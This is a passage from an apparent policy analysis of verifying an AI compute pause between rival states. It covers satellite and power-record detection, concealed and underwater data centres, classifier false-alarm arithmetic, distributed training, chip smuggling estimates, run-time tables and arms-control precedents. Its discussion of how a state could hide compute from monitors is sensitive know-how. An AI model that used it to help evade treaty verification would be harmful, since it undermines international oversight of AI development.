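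Electricity records also become less useful as facilities get smaller. A steady load of 10 MW can have several innocent explanations. A steady 1 MW could come from a large hospital, a cold-storage warehouse or a telephone exchange, and a steady 100 kW would not stand out among the millions of mid-sized commercial customers in the United States. Smaller sites also employ fewer people and appear in fewer public documents, so informants and researchers have less to report.

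The compute threshold determines whether a facility too small to detect could violate a pause. Satellites would probably miss a site with 1,000 H100s. In a little over three weeks, such a site could pass the limit of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, but it would need more than 60 years to reach 10^27 FLOP.

Searches of public sources seem to miss larger data centres than image recognition does. Epoch AI, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, warned that some sites are too obscure to appear in news, rumours or databases, and that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to significant compute. 100 MW is ten times the power of Koopmanschap and Barten's 10,000-chip facility, and Epoch AI was searching a country where local authorities publish building permits. The two figures are compatible because Epoch AI was describing how it finds places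 to look, whereas the 10 MW figure comes from what a program can recognise in an image. A state searching a rival's territory must both find candidate sites and recognise data centres in images of them.

### What concealment changes

Koopmanschap and Barten rate satellites and electricity records as only partly effective at detecting a concealed facility with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and ineffective at detecting one with 10,000. They believe that hiding the larger facility would be difficult, and they list concealment among the subjects that need more research. Their statement about sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents therefore mostly reflects what they don't know. It does not mean that such sites probably exist, or that an intelligence agency would fail to find one.

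In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) studied in detail how outsiders might find a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Several types of sensor would miss such a site once it was running. Optical satellites receive no usable light from equipment at 35 metres, the depth of current commercial capsules, and radar satellites receive almost no echo. In most open coastal water, the site's heat would warm the surface by less than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 °C.

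The site's transformers would hum at 100 or 120 Hz, but a listening buoy would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 km to detect them, probably inside the rival's territorial waters. Ships' generators, offshore wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so the hum alone would be weak evidence of a hidden facility.

Construction would be much easier to notice. About 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables that a cluster this large would need. These ships carry transponders, and radar satellites can detect ships that turn theirs off. The steel capsules would have to come from one of a few large shipyards, which satellites can also watch. Ships would also have to keep returning to make repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three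 hours.

For these reasons, Teague and colleagues think a rival is comparatively unlikely to build on the seabed. They think a site underground or in an ordinary industrial building would be easier to hide because its construction would attract less attention, although outsiders might have a better chance of finding it once it was finished.

A site of a given size can be detectable during construction and undetectable a year later. Teague and colleagues point out that monitors will see no sign of a cable laid before they start watching, and the same should be true of much construction on land. A state that starts looking only when a pause begins, or when one collapses, has missed the best chance to find what its rival has already built.

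### Clymer's classifier

The 10,000 figure for unconcealed sites rests largely on one program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program found every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample. It missed four sites of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, one of them a small university cluster.

Koopmanschap and Barten add that the program missed every site below 10 MW in the sample. The four sites it missed must therefore have been the only ones below 10 MW, and the test included nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW. The 10 MW figure is a round number that happens to separate the sites the program found from those it missed. Detection might fail at 12 MW on a harder sample, or still work at 4 MW.

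Converting power into a number of chips adds more uncertainty. By Epoch AI's fuller accounting, 10,000 H100s need 18 to 21 MW, so a 10 MW site holds only about 5,000 of them. But newer chips do more computing per megawatt. After two years of improvement at the rate Scher and Thiergart assume, a cluster equal to 10,000 H100s would draw about 4 MW for its computing equipment, and Clymer's test gives no information about sites of that size. If the breaking point stays fixed in megawatts, it therefore rises in H100-equivalents as chips improve.

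Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many sites above 10 MW their sample contained, so it is unclear how reliable the perfect score for those sites is. If a program finds all 10 sites in a sample, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). With 100 sites, the limit would be 3%. The sample presumably consisted of known data centres that their operators had not tried to hide, so even a large sample would not show how well the program finds hidden ones.

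They also give no false-positive rate, the share of other buildings that the program wrongly labels as data centres. This gap is more serious, because a program that labelled every building a data centre would also find every data centre above 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that one study is enough to show that detection is possible at this scale, and that agencies with more resources may be able to detect smaller sites. That is reasonable if detection means recognising a data centre in a picture of one, but analysts searching a whole country also need to know how often the program mislabels other buildings.

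Overall accuracy does not measure how well a program can find a hidden data centre. *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery* (Buskirk, 2016), an earlier attempt at automatic recognition, tuned classifiers to maximise the share of images labelled correctly. This makes sense if data centres are common in the test images. But in a search for one hidden site among 30,000 buildings, a program that never flagged anything would miss the site and still be more than 99.99% accurate.

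### False alarms

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it flags a hidden site 95% of the time, and a false-positive rate of 5%. These numbers are invented, but they would be respectable for many tests. If the detector examines one hidden site and 1,000 innocent ones, it will probably flag the hidden site along with about 50 innocent ones. With 30,000 innocent sites, it will flag about 1,500. The share of flags that are correct is roughly:

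sensitivity ÷ (sensitivity + false-positive rate × number of innocent sites)

Just under 2% of the detector's flags would be correct with 1,000 innocent sites, but only 0.06%, or about one in 1,600, would be correct with 30,000, even though the detector is equally good in both cases. To make half of its flags correct among 30,000 sites, its designers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.003%.

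The two totals are close to real counts of data centres. The estimate of 335 to 1,325 sites above 10 MW comes from a 2023 survey by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, which also estimated, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, that there were 10,000 to 30,000 sites above 0.1 MW. The example detector would wrongly flag 17 to 66 of the sites above 10 MW, but 500 to 1,500 of those above 0.1 MW. Lowering the minimum size a hundredfold therefore gives analysts roughly 20 to 30 times as many innocent sites to clear, and the smaller sites each offer fewer clues.

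A real search would be harder in one respect, because satellite images show buildings of every kind. If analysts ran the example detector over a million buildings, it would flag 50,000. But a watching state needs to search only its rival's territory, can exclude data centres whose owners and customers it already knows, and can focus on buildings built since its last survey.

The detector would flag about 50 of the 1,000 innocent sites even if there were no hidden site. A list of flagged sites is therefore not evidence of cheating, though a government that already distrusts its rival may treat it as evidence.

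A state with inspectors could eventually visit all 50 sites on a list. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites nuclear inspections between the United States and Russia as a precedent for AI inspections. Those took place at a rate of 18 a year. At that rate, inspectors would need almost three years to visit 50 sites and 83 years to visit 1,500. Without inspectors, analysts have to clear each site some other way.

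### Combining methods

A second method can catch a site that the first one misses. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this of satellite images and electricity records, since a building that looks ordinary may still draw an extraordinary amount of power. If the methods fail independently, so that a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely, then:

P(at least one detects the site) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

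where each p is one method's chance of detecting the site. Three mediocre methods with chances of 50%, 40% and 30% would together find it 79% of the time.

False alarms accumulate in the same way. If analysts follow up every site that any of three detectors flags, and each detector has a 5% false-positive rate, they will follow up about 143 of every 1,000 innocent sites. They can instead follow up only the sites that every detector flags. The first detector flags 50 of the 1,000 innocent sites, and a second, equally good detector clears all but two or three of those, but the chance of keeping the hidden site on the list falls from 95% to 90%. With 30,000 innocent sites, three detectors reduce the innocent sites on the list to about four, with a 14% chance of losing the hidden site.

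This arithmetic fails if the methods tend to miss the same sites, and concealment makes that likely. A government determined to hide a project can restrict its staff, purchases and outward appearance at the same time. The water above a seabed site would hide it from optical, radar and thermal satellites alike. Small size has a similar effect because it weakens the visual, electrical and human evidence together.

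Combining detection methods can help much less when the same sites tend to evade all of them. Three independent methods that each detect half of all hidden sites would together find 87.5% of them. Suppose instead that half of the sites are run carelessly and half carefully, and that each method has a 90% chance of detecting a careless site and a 10% chance of detecting a careful one. Each method still detects half of all sites, but together the three find only 64% of them, and only 27% of the careful ones. A state that estimated its methods' reliability from the sites it had already found would overestimate it, because most of those sites would be careless ones.

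Concealment can also create evidence. Teague and colleagues note that exclusion zones and limits on fishing boats around a seabed site would attract suspicion. But a secretive state restricts access to many places for other reasons, so these restrictions can help investigators decide where to search but can't establish what is there.

Baker and colleagues offer the most developed plan for combining methods, with six "largely independent" layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance alone. Three of the layers are security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues list only national intelligence as possibly feasible for a state acting alone, and they call its effectiveness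 unclear. They treat satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements. A state without its rival's cooperation therefore keeps one of the six layers and the supplements, and loses most of the plan's redundancy.

### Training spread over many sites

Developers prefer to train a model in one building, where fast connections link the chips. Newer algorithms let separate groups of chips each train a copy of the model for a while and then exchange compressed updates over ordinary internet connections. Rahman, who works at MIRI, modelled this kind of training and found that a developer could exceed every compute threshold proposed so far using only clusters too small to need registration.

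That finding extrapolates a long way, because the largest published run that used these algorithms took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the limit Scher and colleagues propose, and Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to much smaller experiments. Rahman considers the basic conclusion robust but the exact values very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, outsiders could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training within a decade.

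A cluster at the registration limit of 16 H100-equivalents draws very roughly 16 kW, far less than the container-sized facility that already has no visible signature. Satellites and electricity records therefore cannot reveal a network of such clusters. Rahman warns that investigators who found one cluster might be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger operation. The clusters must send their updates over the internet, but Rahman rates traffic monitoring very low because most internet traffic is encrypted and each cluster would send no more than a household connection can carry.

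MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a summary of the same research, nevertheless argues that an evader would be "highly unlikely" to keep such an operation secret. The chip tracking in its draft agreement would leave few chips for a secret network. Technicians would have to set up and maintain tens of thousands of sites, and any technician could report the project in return for protection and a reward. Inspectors who visited one suspicious site might find evidence that led to the others.

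MIRI would also require owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This would limit the size of the model that an unregistered cluster can hold and force an evader to use about five times as many clusters. According to the summary, the change would nearly double an evader's costs, but according to Rahman's full paper, it would raise them by about 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

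If investigators have an independent 1% chance of discovering each site, their chance of finding at least one is about 10% in a network of 10 sites, 63% with 100, and nearly 100% with 1,000. However, a state would probably protect all its sites in the same way, so if one escaped notice, the others would be more likely to escape it too.

Rahman's ratings are less favourable when the evader is a state. The table adds an assessment of what a watching government would still have if that state also refused to cooperate.

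| Countermeasure | Against non-state groups | Against states | What remains after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Export records, and location checks on chips that support them |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | A rule that nobody can check on the spot |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Nothing |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Informants who can reach somebody abroad |
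| Monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Interception outside the rival's control |
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Nothing |

No measure is rated "high" against a state, and Rahman says that none of them would defeat a determined state on its own. The optimistic conclusion depends on combining them, but chip tracking, the memory limit and inspections all need the rival's participation. Without it, whistleblowers would also lose the treaty's promise of safe harbour. Location checks could not replace these measures soon, because today's chips lack the necessary mechanisms and owners cannot add them to many existing chip models.

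A refusal also weakens the argument about the number of sites. An evader inside MIRI's agreement needs many sites because each must stay below the registration limit. A state that has refused registration has no such limit, so it could use fewer, larger sites, with fewer technicians who might talk. Scher and Thiergart worried that groups of about 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run. This is one reason they favor tracking chips "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers", and they conclude that monitors may have to watch even relatively small facilities.

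*The Closing Window* (2026) lists several possible responses to distributed training, including memory limits, a lower size limit for unmonitored clusters and help from internet providers, but only a direct search by intelligence agencies would work against a state that rejects the others. The agencies could start by looking for large hardware purchases. A distributed run needs more hardware than a centralised one, and Rahman estimates that training a model on the scale of Llama 3.1-405B this way would require $441 million worth. Rahman considers spending of that size easy to detect when it comes from private companies in market economies, but that is little help against a government that buys from its own chipmakers.

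If the chips come from abroad, people outside the rival's territory may know about them. The US Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would reward informants who report violations of chip export controls. A freight company employee in a third country could report violations under such a scheme without the rival's permission.

Agencies could also try to recruit somebody who helps run the network, or break into its computers. The sites have to coordinate, so access to one might reveal others. Finding a few sites might not stop the training, because some newer methods keep working when individual sites drop out. Rahman therefore recommends that inspectors visit all suspected sites in a coordinated operation, which a state without access to them cannot do.

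## How many chips could go uncounted, and what could they train before discovery?

A government that cannot find every small site can also estimate how many chips a rival could have put aside. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide each cluster of 5,000 AI chips, "if they have the chips to begin with". That estimate puts an upper bound on the total size of the rival's hidden clusters, wherever they are. It also indicates how fast those clusters could complete a forbidden training run, and therefore how long outsiders would have to notice.

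### Subtracting the chips with known owners

Chip accounting from outside is a subtraction:

unexplained chips = chips produced − chips retired − chips with known owners

Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data, which put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million or so, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some small known companies and some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave on the order of a million chips untraced. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

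The limit covers the whole world, so it probably overstates how many unexplained chips any single state holds. A million H100-equivalents would draw about a gigawatt, so their owner would almost certainly have to spread them over many sites.

In other respects the limit may be too low. A 5% error in the production total would add or remove a million chips, as many as the whole estimate. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had traced 78% of chips to an owner when its catalogue of data centres covered only 15% of them. An owner can resell chips without telling anyone, and a government can take over chips that its own companies bought openly.

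The same subtraction can be done on a smaller scale for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 chips does not prove smuggling or show where those chips are. But an analyst who looked only at import records would have listed all 136,000 as chips with a known owner.

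The total for the end of 2025 may have been slightly higher than 20.2 million. In April 2026, Epoch AI equated 660,000 H100-equivalents with roughly 3% of the world's stock at that date, which implies about 22 million. The two figures are close, which suggests that the 20.2 million are H100-equivalents and not physical chips. Factories have shipped many more chips since the end of 2025, so the number of unexplained chips has probably grown, unless researchers have traced chips to their owners faster than factories shipped new ones.

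### What smuggling reveals

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smuggling since then gives some idea of how many chips can escape notice when buyers do not cooperate. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in the country.

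Epoch AI reached this number in two ways. On the export side, it started by adding up the diversions alleged in indictments and investigative journalism, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90% of that total: Megaspeed, and a case in which American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China.

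Epoch AI then had to guess what share of all smuggling had been discovered. It used a median of 25% and a range from 10% to 80%, partly because investigators catch about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. If the list were entirely accurate, a 25% detection rate would imply about 1.1 million smuggled H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate is lower because some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have reached China.

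On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells a year. Reporters had found more than 70 dealers in one investigation and nearly 100 in another. Sales per dealer are much less certain, so Epoch AI assumed a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then raised the total to allow for buyers who import chips without a dealer.

The table compares the results with estimates by the newsletter ChinaTalk and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that published *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025).

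| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public allegations alone | To end of 2025 | 282,000 | – |
| Epoch AI, from diverted shipments | To end of 2025 | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from the resale market | To end of 2025 | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | To end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
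| CNAS | 2024 only | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Epoch AI based its resale model on the one from CNAS, and ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024. Epoch AI also acknowledges that it cannot tell from the evidence whether 10% or 80% of smuggling is detected. The ranges are therefore more informative than the central figures. For a government estimating the most its rival could be hiding, the relevant number is the upper end, 1.6 million.

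The chips allegedly smuggled into China also affect the subtraction. They total 282,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of what China imported legally or made itself, which would therefore be about 1.1 million. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure for China is almost the same, so it probably leaves out smuggled chips. Those are presumably counted among the 3.36 million with other owners, or under the company that first bought them.

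Most of the smuggled chips are probably not in one secret facility. Dealers described orders of 200 to 300 chips, with a few in the thousands, and many buyers seem to be ordinary companies. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and reporters can interview them. A government that wanted a secret cluster could avoid the open market, making its purchases harder to detect than the ones Epoch AI estimated.

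Trade records can expose smuggling routes but reveal only a small share of the chips smuggled. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy roughly 450 H100s. Inspections by the manufacturer also have limits. One broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff, yet Epoch AI includes its 2,400 chips among those that smugglers allegedly diverted.

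Discoveries can also come late. Epoch AI notes that the US Commerce Department put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before an indictment made the allegations public, so the government evidently suspected something before outsiders knew. But it was investigating an American company under American law, which is much easier than investigating a state project in China.

### Chips that never cross a border

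Epoch AI's total of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents combines legal imports with chips that China made itself. China had imported about 220,000 H100-equivalents of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the controls, so Chinese factories made at most about 900,000. The number is probably well below that, because companies also legally imported other Nvidia models.

The security company Recorded Future (2025) thought China's chip industry was unlikely to meet the country's growing demand for AI chips. In November 2026, Bessent said China was ordering few H200s because it was developing competing chips. This suggests that the gap between domestic supply and demand may be closing, though the low orders could also reflect a political decision to buy less from Nvidia.

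Analysts can estimate a factory's output from outside if they know enough about its production:

chips per year = wafers per year × chips per wafer × share of chips that work

A wafer is the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once. As an invented example, suppose a plant processes 24,000 wafers a year, each with room for 60 AI chips. It would produce 288,000 working chips a year if 20% of the chips work, and 720,000 if 50% do. Analysts may be able to infer the number of wafers from the plant's size and equipment purchases, but the share of chips that work is a trade secret. In this example, not knowing that share leaves an uncertainty of 432,000 chips a year, and analysts still have to convert the total into H100-equivalents.

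Imported parts are a second basis for estimating output. Koopmanschap and Barten name the three producers of high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. As long as Chinese chipmakers depend on these companies, the memory they can buy limits how many AI chips they can finish, and sales records can be used to estimate that limit. Stockpiles and smuggled memory would raise the limit, and a Chinese producer of comparable memory would remove it. Chip accounting will therefore probably become less reliable as China's chip industry becomes more independent.

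### How long a forbidden run takes

The number of hidden chips determines how quickly a rival could break a FLOP limit. Large training runs often achieve less than half of their chips' nominal speed, so the table assumes 40%, or 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second for each H100.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
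| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

These times are close to the minimum because they assume that the chips run without interruption on a single model and that adding chips does not reduce efficiency. A million chips scattered over many sites would probably take considerably longer than the time in the bottom row.

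Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the watching state has to find the facility before training starts. A site with 10,000 chips needs only three days to reach that limit, and even a site with 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, needs only a month. Under a 10^25 limit, the watching state also has to find the site before training starts if the rival may have 10,000 or more hidden chips. Under a 10^26 limit, there might be time to discover a site with 10,000 chips during the run, but not one with 100,000.

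A 10^27 limit leaves more time for detection. A run of that size would take eight years on 10,000 chips and more than nine months on 100,000, so observers might find the site before training finished. But it would take only a month on a million chips, if the rival could make them work together. A state that plans to detect violations during training therefore needs some assurance that its rival has not hidden several hundred thousand chips, and the smuggling estimates do not provide it.

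If the rival trains in a data centre that it already uses openly for inference, there is no construction to notice, so the warning period lasts only as long as the training run.

### What makes detection timely

Detection is timely if it happens early enough for a response to stop the violation from paying off. In the simplest terms:

time to notice + time to confirm + time to respond < time from the first visible step to the payoff

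Suppose a government needs six months to notice a suspicious site, three to confirm what it is and three to respond, for a total of twelve. A rival with 100,000 chips could reach 10^27 FLOP in less than ten months, so the response would come too late if the first visible sign appeared when training began. If the rival had to build the data centre first, which normally takes 18 to 30 months, construction and training would together take at least 27 months, and the government could respond in time.

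The answer also depends on how much compute a violator needs to gain something from cheating. Passing 10^24 FLOP would violate the MIRI draft but gain the violator little, because anyone can download models that took several times as much compute to train. If a model became dangerous only at 10^27 FLOP, a site with 10,000 chips would break the rule in three days but need eight years to reach the dangerous level. Discovery in the second year would still leave at least six years to stop the site before it trained a dangerous model.

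This is a good argument for setting the limit well below the level governments fear, although better algorithms would reduce the margin and nobody knows where the dangerous level is. The margin helps only if governments respond to the first violation instead of waiting for a dangerous model.

A violator would also need more than one training run. Developers test many designs and discard most of them, and a secret project would have to run its own experiments on the same limited stock of chips. It could skip much of this work by copying a published method, but not if the state behind it wanted to overtake everyone else.

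### How the chance of discovery accumulates

The longer a hidden project lasts, the more opportunities there are to discover it. If the chance of discovery is the same each year and does not depend on what happened before, then:

P(discovery within n years) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the yearly chance. Suppose p is 20%. The chance of discovery is 36% after two years, 67% after five and 89% after ten, and half of all such projects would come to light in just over three years.

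Short training runs are much harder to catch. At the same yearly rate, the chance of discovering a project during a three-day run is about 0.2%. It rises to 1.8% for a run of 29 days, 16% for 290 days and 83% for eight years. To have even a 50% chance of catching a 29-day run in progress, the watching state would need a yearly chance of discovery of more than 99.9%. It is far more likely to discover the project during construction. Two years of building followed by a 29-day run would give a total chance of about 37%, of which the run itself adds only about one percentage point.

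The yearly chance of discovery is probably highest while the rival is buying chips and building, and lower once the site is running. Some projects are also better hidden than others. If half of all projects had a 35% yearly chance of discovery and the other half 5%, the average in the first year would still be 20%. But after ten years the watching state would have found only 69% of them, compared with 89% if all were alike, and almost all the projects still undiscovered would be from the better-hidden half. Ten years without a discovery should therefore reassure a government less than the simple formula suggests.

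### The AI 2040 model

*AI 2040*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in July 2026, includes a model of a covert Chinese project. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its "Plan A", the United States and China jointly regulate AI and delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, a contributor to the scenario, reports the project's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Most AI chips are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview about the plan, similarly estimates that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could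 declare.

The model also estimates how much compute China could divert without the United States obtaining unambiguous evidence, if China began a year before the agreement and both sides acted competently. The 80% range is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute. The branch of the scenario in which China cheats assumes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. About half of those 200 million are doing AI research, so the open projects have about 200 times the covert project's research compute.

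The 98.5% and the 500,000 measure different quantities. In 2029, 1.5% of the world's chips would be 3 million, six times the size of the covert project. Alexander also applies the percentage to China's chips alone, which would make the missing number much smaller. The million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten leave untraced are about 5% of the world's stock, and the same share in 2029 would be 10 million. Their figure reflects what public researchers can trace today, whereas under Plan A two governments would have access to customer records.

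The AI Futures Project puts the covert project's chance of success below 10% in this scenario. To succeed, the project has to stay secret and make progress fast enough, so the estimate does not mean that the United States would detect 90% of such projects. For example, if a project had a 50% chance of staying secret and, when it did, a 15% chance of being fast enough, it would succeed 7.5% of the time, even though half of such projects would escape detection.

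### Without a cooperative rival

Plan A's estimates depend on cooperation at nearly every stage. According to Alexander, both governments order chipmakers to sell only to licensed customers and let each other's auditors into the factories. They then move almost all existing chips into data centres that both sides can inspect. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare. The scenario also assumes that the American government consistently makes good decisions.

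If China refused to cooperate, the United States could still ask Nvidia for its customer records and Taiwan for TSMC's, but it could not demand records from Huawei or SMIC, the main Chinese chip manufacturer. Locating 98.5% of the chips would also be less useful if the United States could not check what they were doing.

A compute pause also removes one of the model's main reasons for optimism. Plan A limits algorithmic progress but lets the monitored stock of chips grow, so a covert project falls further behind over time. Alexander reports that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Under a pause, the monitored chips would not be training more powerful models, so the threat from a covert project would depend on its absolute size. A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, each running at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, would pass 10^24 FLOP in less than an hour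 and a half and 10^27 in 58 days.

The model's developers acknowledge that it is uncertain. They had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and list the subject among those that most need further research. They expect that by 2040, tools such as reliable lie detectors would make them very confident that no covert project existed. They still think observers would very likely discover a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents without those tools, but they are less sure.

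A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that China might cheat even with little hope of winning, because the agreement would slow the United States in any case. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that a 10% chance of success is low enough to deter cheating. The chance of success matters less to a government that already gains from the agreement and expects to lose little if its secret project is discovered.

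*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that China may not want such an agreement, since it may not expect to fall behind. The essay also contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, because radar can show that a missile is in the air, while a warning about AI might depend on a panel of experts who disagree. Confirming a violation would then take longer, even if the first evidence arrived early.

Some readers think the danger from covert projects is smaller than the model implies. One, commenting on the AI Futures Project's scenario, proposed that governments destroy the chip factories and much of the existing chip stock. The commenter thought espionage would then have a better than 70% chance of exposing a covert project, and doubted that either power would risk one. That figure is a personal guess, but it seems reasonable for a long pause. If the chance of discovery were a constant 20% a year, the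 cumulative chance would pass 70% in the sixth year.

A team member replied that a covert project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little under Plan A but might gain a real advantage in a pause lasting decades, because it could keep improving its algorithms after everyone else had stopped. The team had modeled such situations, but the member did not think the outcome was "obvious either way".

Chips could wear out during such a long pause. The commenter believed that most GPUs fail after about five years of use. If so, a project on 10,000 chips would have to replace much of its hardware before reaching 10^27 FLOP. It would need to stockpile spare chips before the pause or obtain new ones during it, which would give analysts who were still counting chips another chance to notice the project.

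## How well did arms control work when states relied on their own surveillance?

Nobody has tried to police a compute pause, so estimates such as the AI Futures Project's rest partly on guesswork. Arms control offers the closest historical evidence. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles without allowing inspections, and since then governments have repeatedly had to judge from outside whether a rival was building a forbidden radar, missile or biological weapon. They did well when the forbidden object was large, slow to build and unlike anything civilian, but much worse when they could see a building and needed to know what people were doing inside it.

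### Counting silos from orbit

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements in 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted each side's missile defences to two areas, with no more than 100 interceptors in each. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. When the State Department (1972) submitted both agreements to President Nixon, it counted 1,054 American land-based launchers and estimated about 1,618 Soviet ones, including those under construction. Neither side could start building more land-based launchers. Each could add submarine launchers, up to 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, but only by dismantling older launchers in exchange.

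Launchers suited such a limit because analysts could count them in satellite images. Most land-based missiles stood in silos, which are concrete shafts that take a long time to build and cannot move. An image can show roughly how big a silo is, though not what is inside when it is closed. According to the text in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), the two sides agreed not to enlarge their silos by more than 10 to 15%, which limited the size of the missiles that would fit.

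Political scientists disagree about what made this possible. Similar talks about a freeze had failed in 1964, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the later success to better satellites. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that military missiles had also become easier to tell apart from civilian rockets. By the 1970s, civilian space rockets burned liquid fuel and stood above ground at launch centres, while military missiles sat in underground silos at isolated sites. If sharper images were enough, better satellites might eventually make an AI compute pause easier to check. But they would help much less if what is being restricted also has to look different from its civilian counterpart, because a data centre looks the same whether or not its owner is training a forbidden model.

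The freeze on missile launchers, which satellites could see, did not limit the number of warheads. The State Department acknowledged that the United States could still convert its launchers to the new Minuteman III and Poseidon missiles. A Minuteman III carried three warheads and a Poseidon usually ten, so the number of warheads rose quickly. A limit on the number or size of AI data centres would have a similar weakness, since owners could fill the permitted buildings with better chips.

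The agreement also left out land-based missiles on mobile launchers. The United States wanted to ban them because they would be hard to verify, but the Soviet Union refused. The two sides also could not agree on what counted as a "heavy" missile, so the American delegation announced its own definition. When the Soviet Union later replaced older missiles with much larger ones, American critics complained of cheating, although Moscow had never accepted that definition. Good images could not settle this dispute because only one side recognised the rule. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, a critical account from a conservative think tank, reported allegations that Moscow had exploited SALT I to the limit of what it permitted, and perhaps beyond.

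In the 1920s and 1930s, the Washington and London naval treaties limited battleships and other large warships without any inspections, so states relied on their own surveillance. Coe and Vaynman explain that these ships took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and journalists could watch. The British Admiralty admitted that it might miss small excesses in tonnage but expected to notice large ones. The treaties held back competition in large warships for more than a decade. The same governments could not agree to limit aircraft, because a factory making civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers.

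### The promise not to interfere

The term "national technical means" comes from the 1972 agreements. Under both, each side will use its own technical means to check compliance, and neither will interfere with the other's or use "deliberate concealment measures" that impede them. Garwin and Sagdeev credit the ABM Treaty with setting the precedent of openly accepting such surveillance. The State Department gave interference with a satellite in orbit as an example of what the treaty would prohibit.

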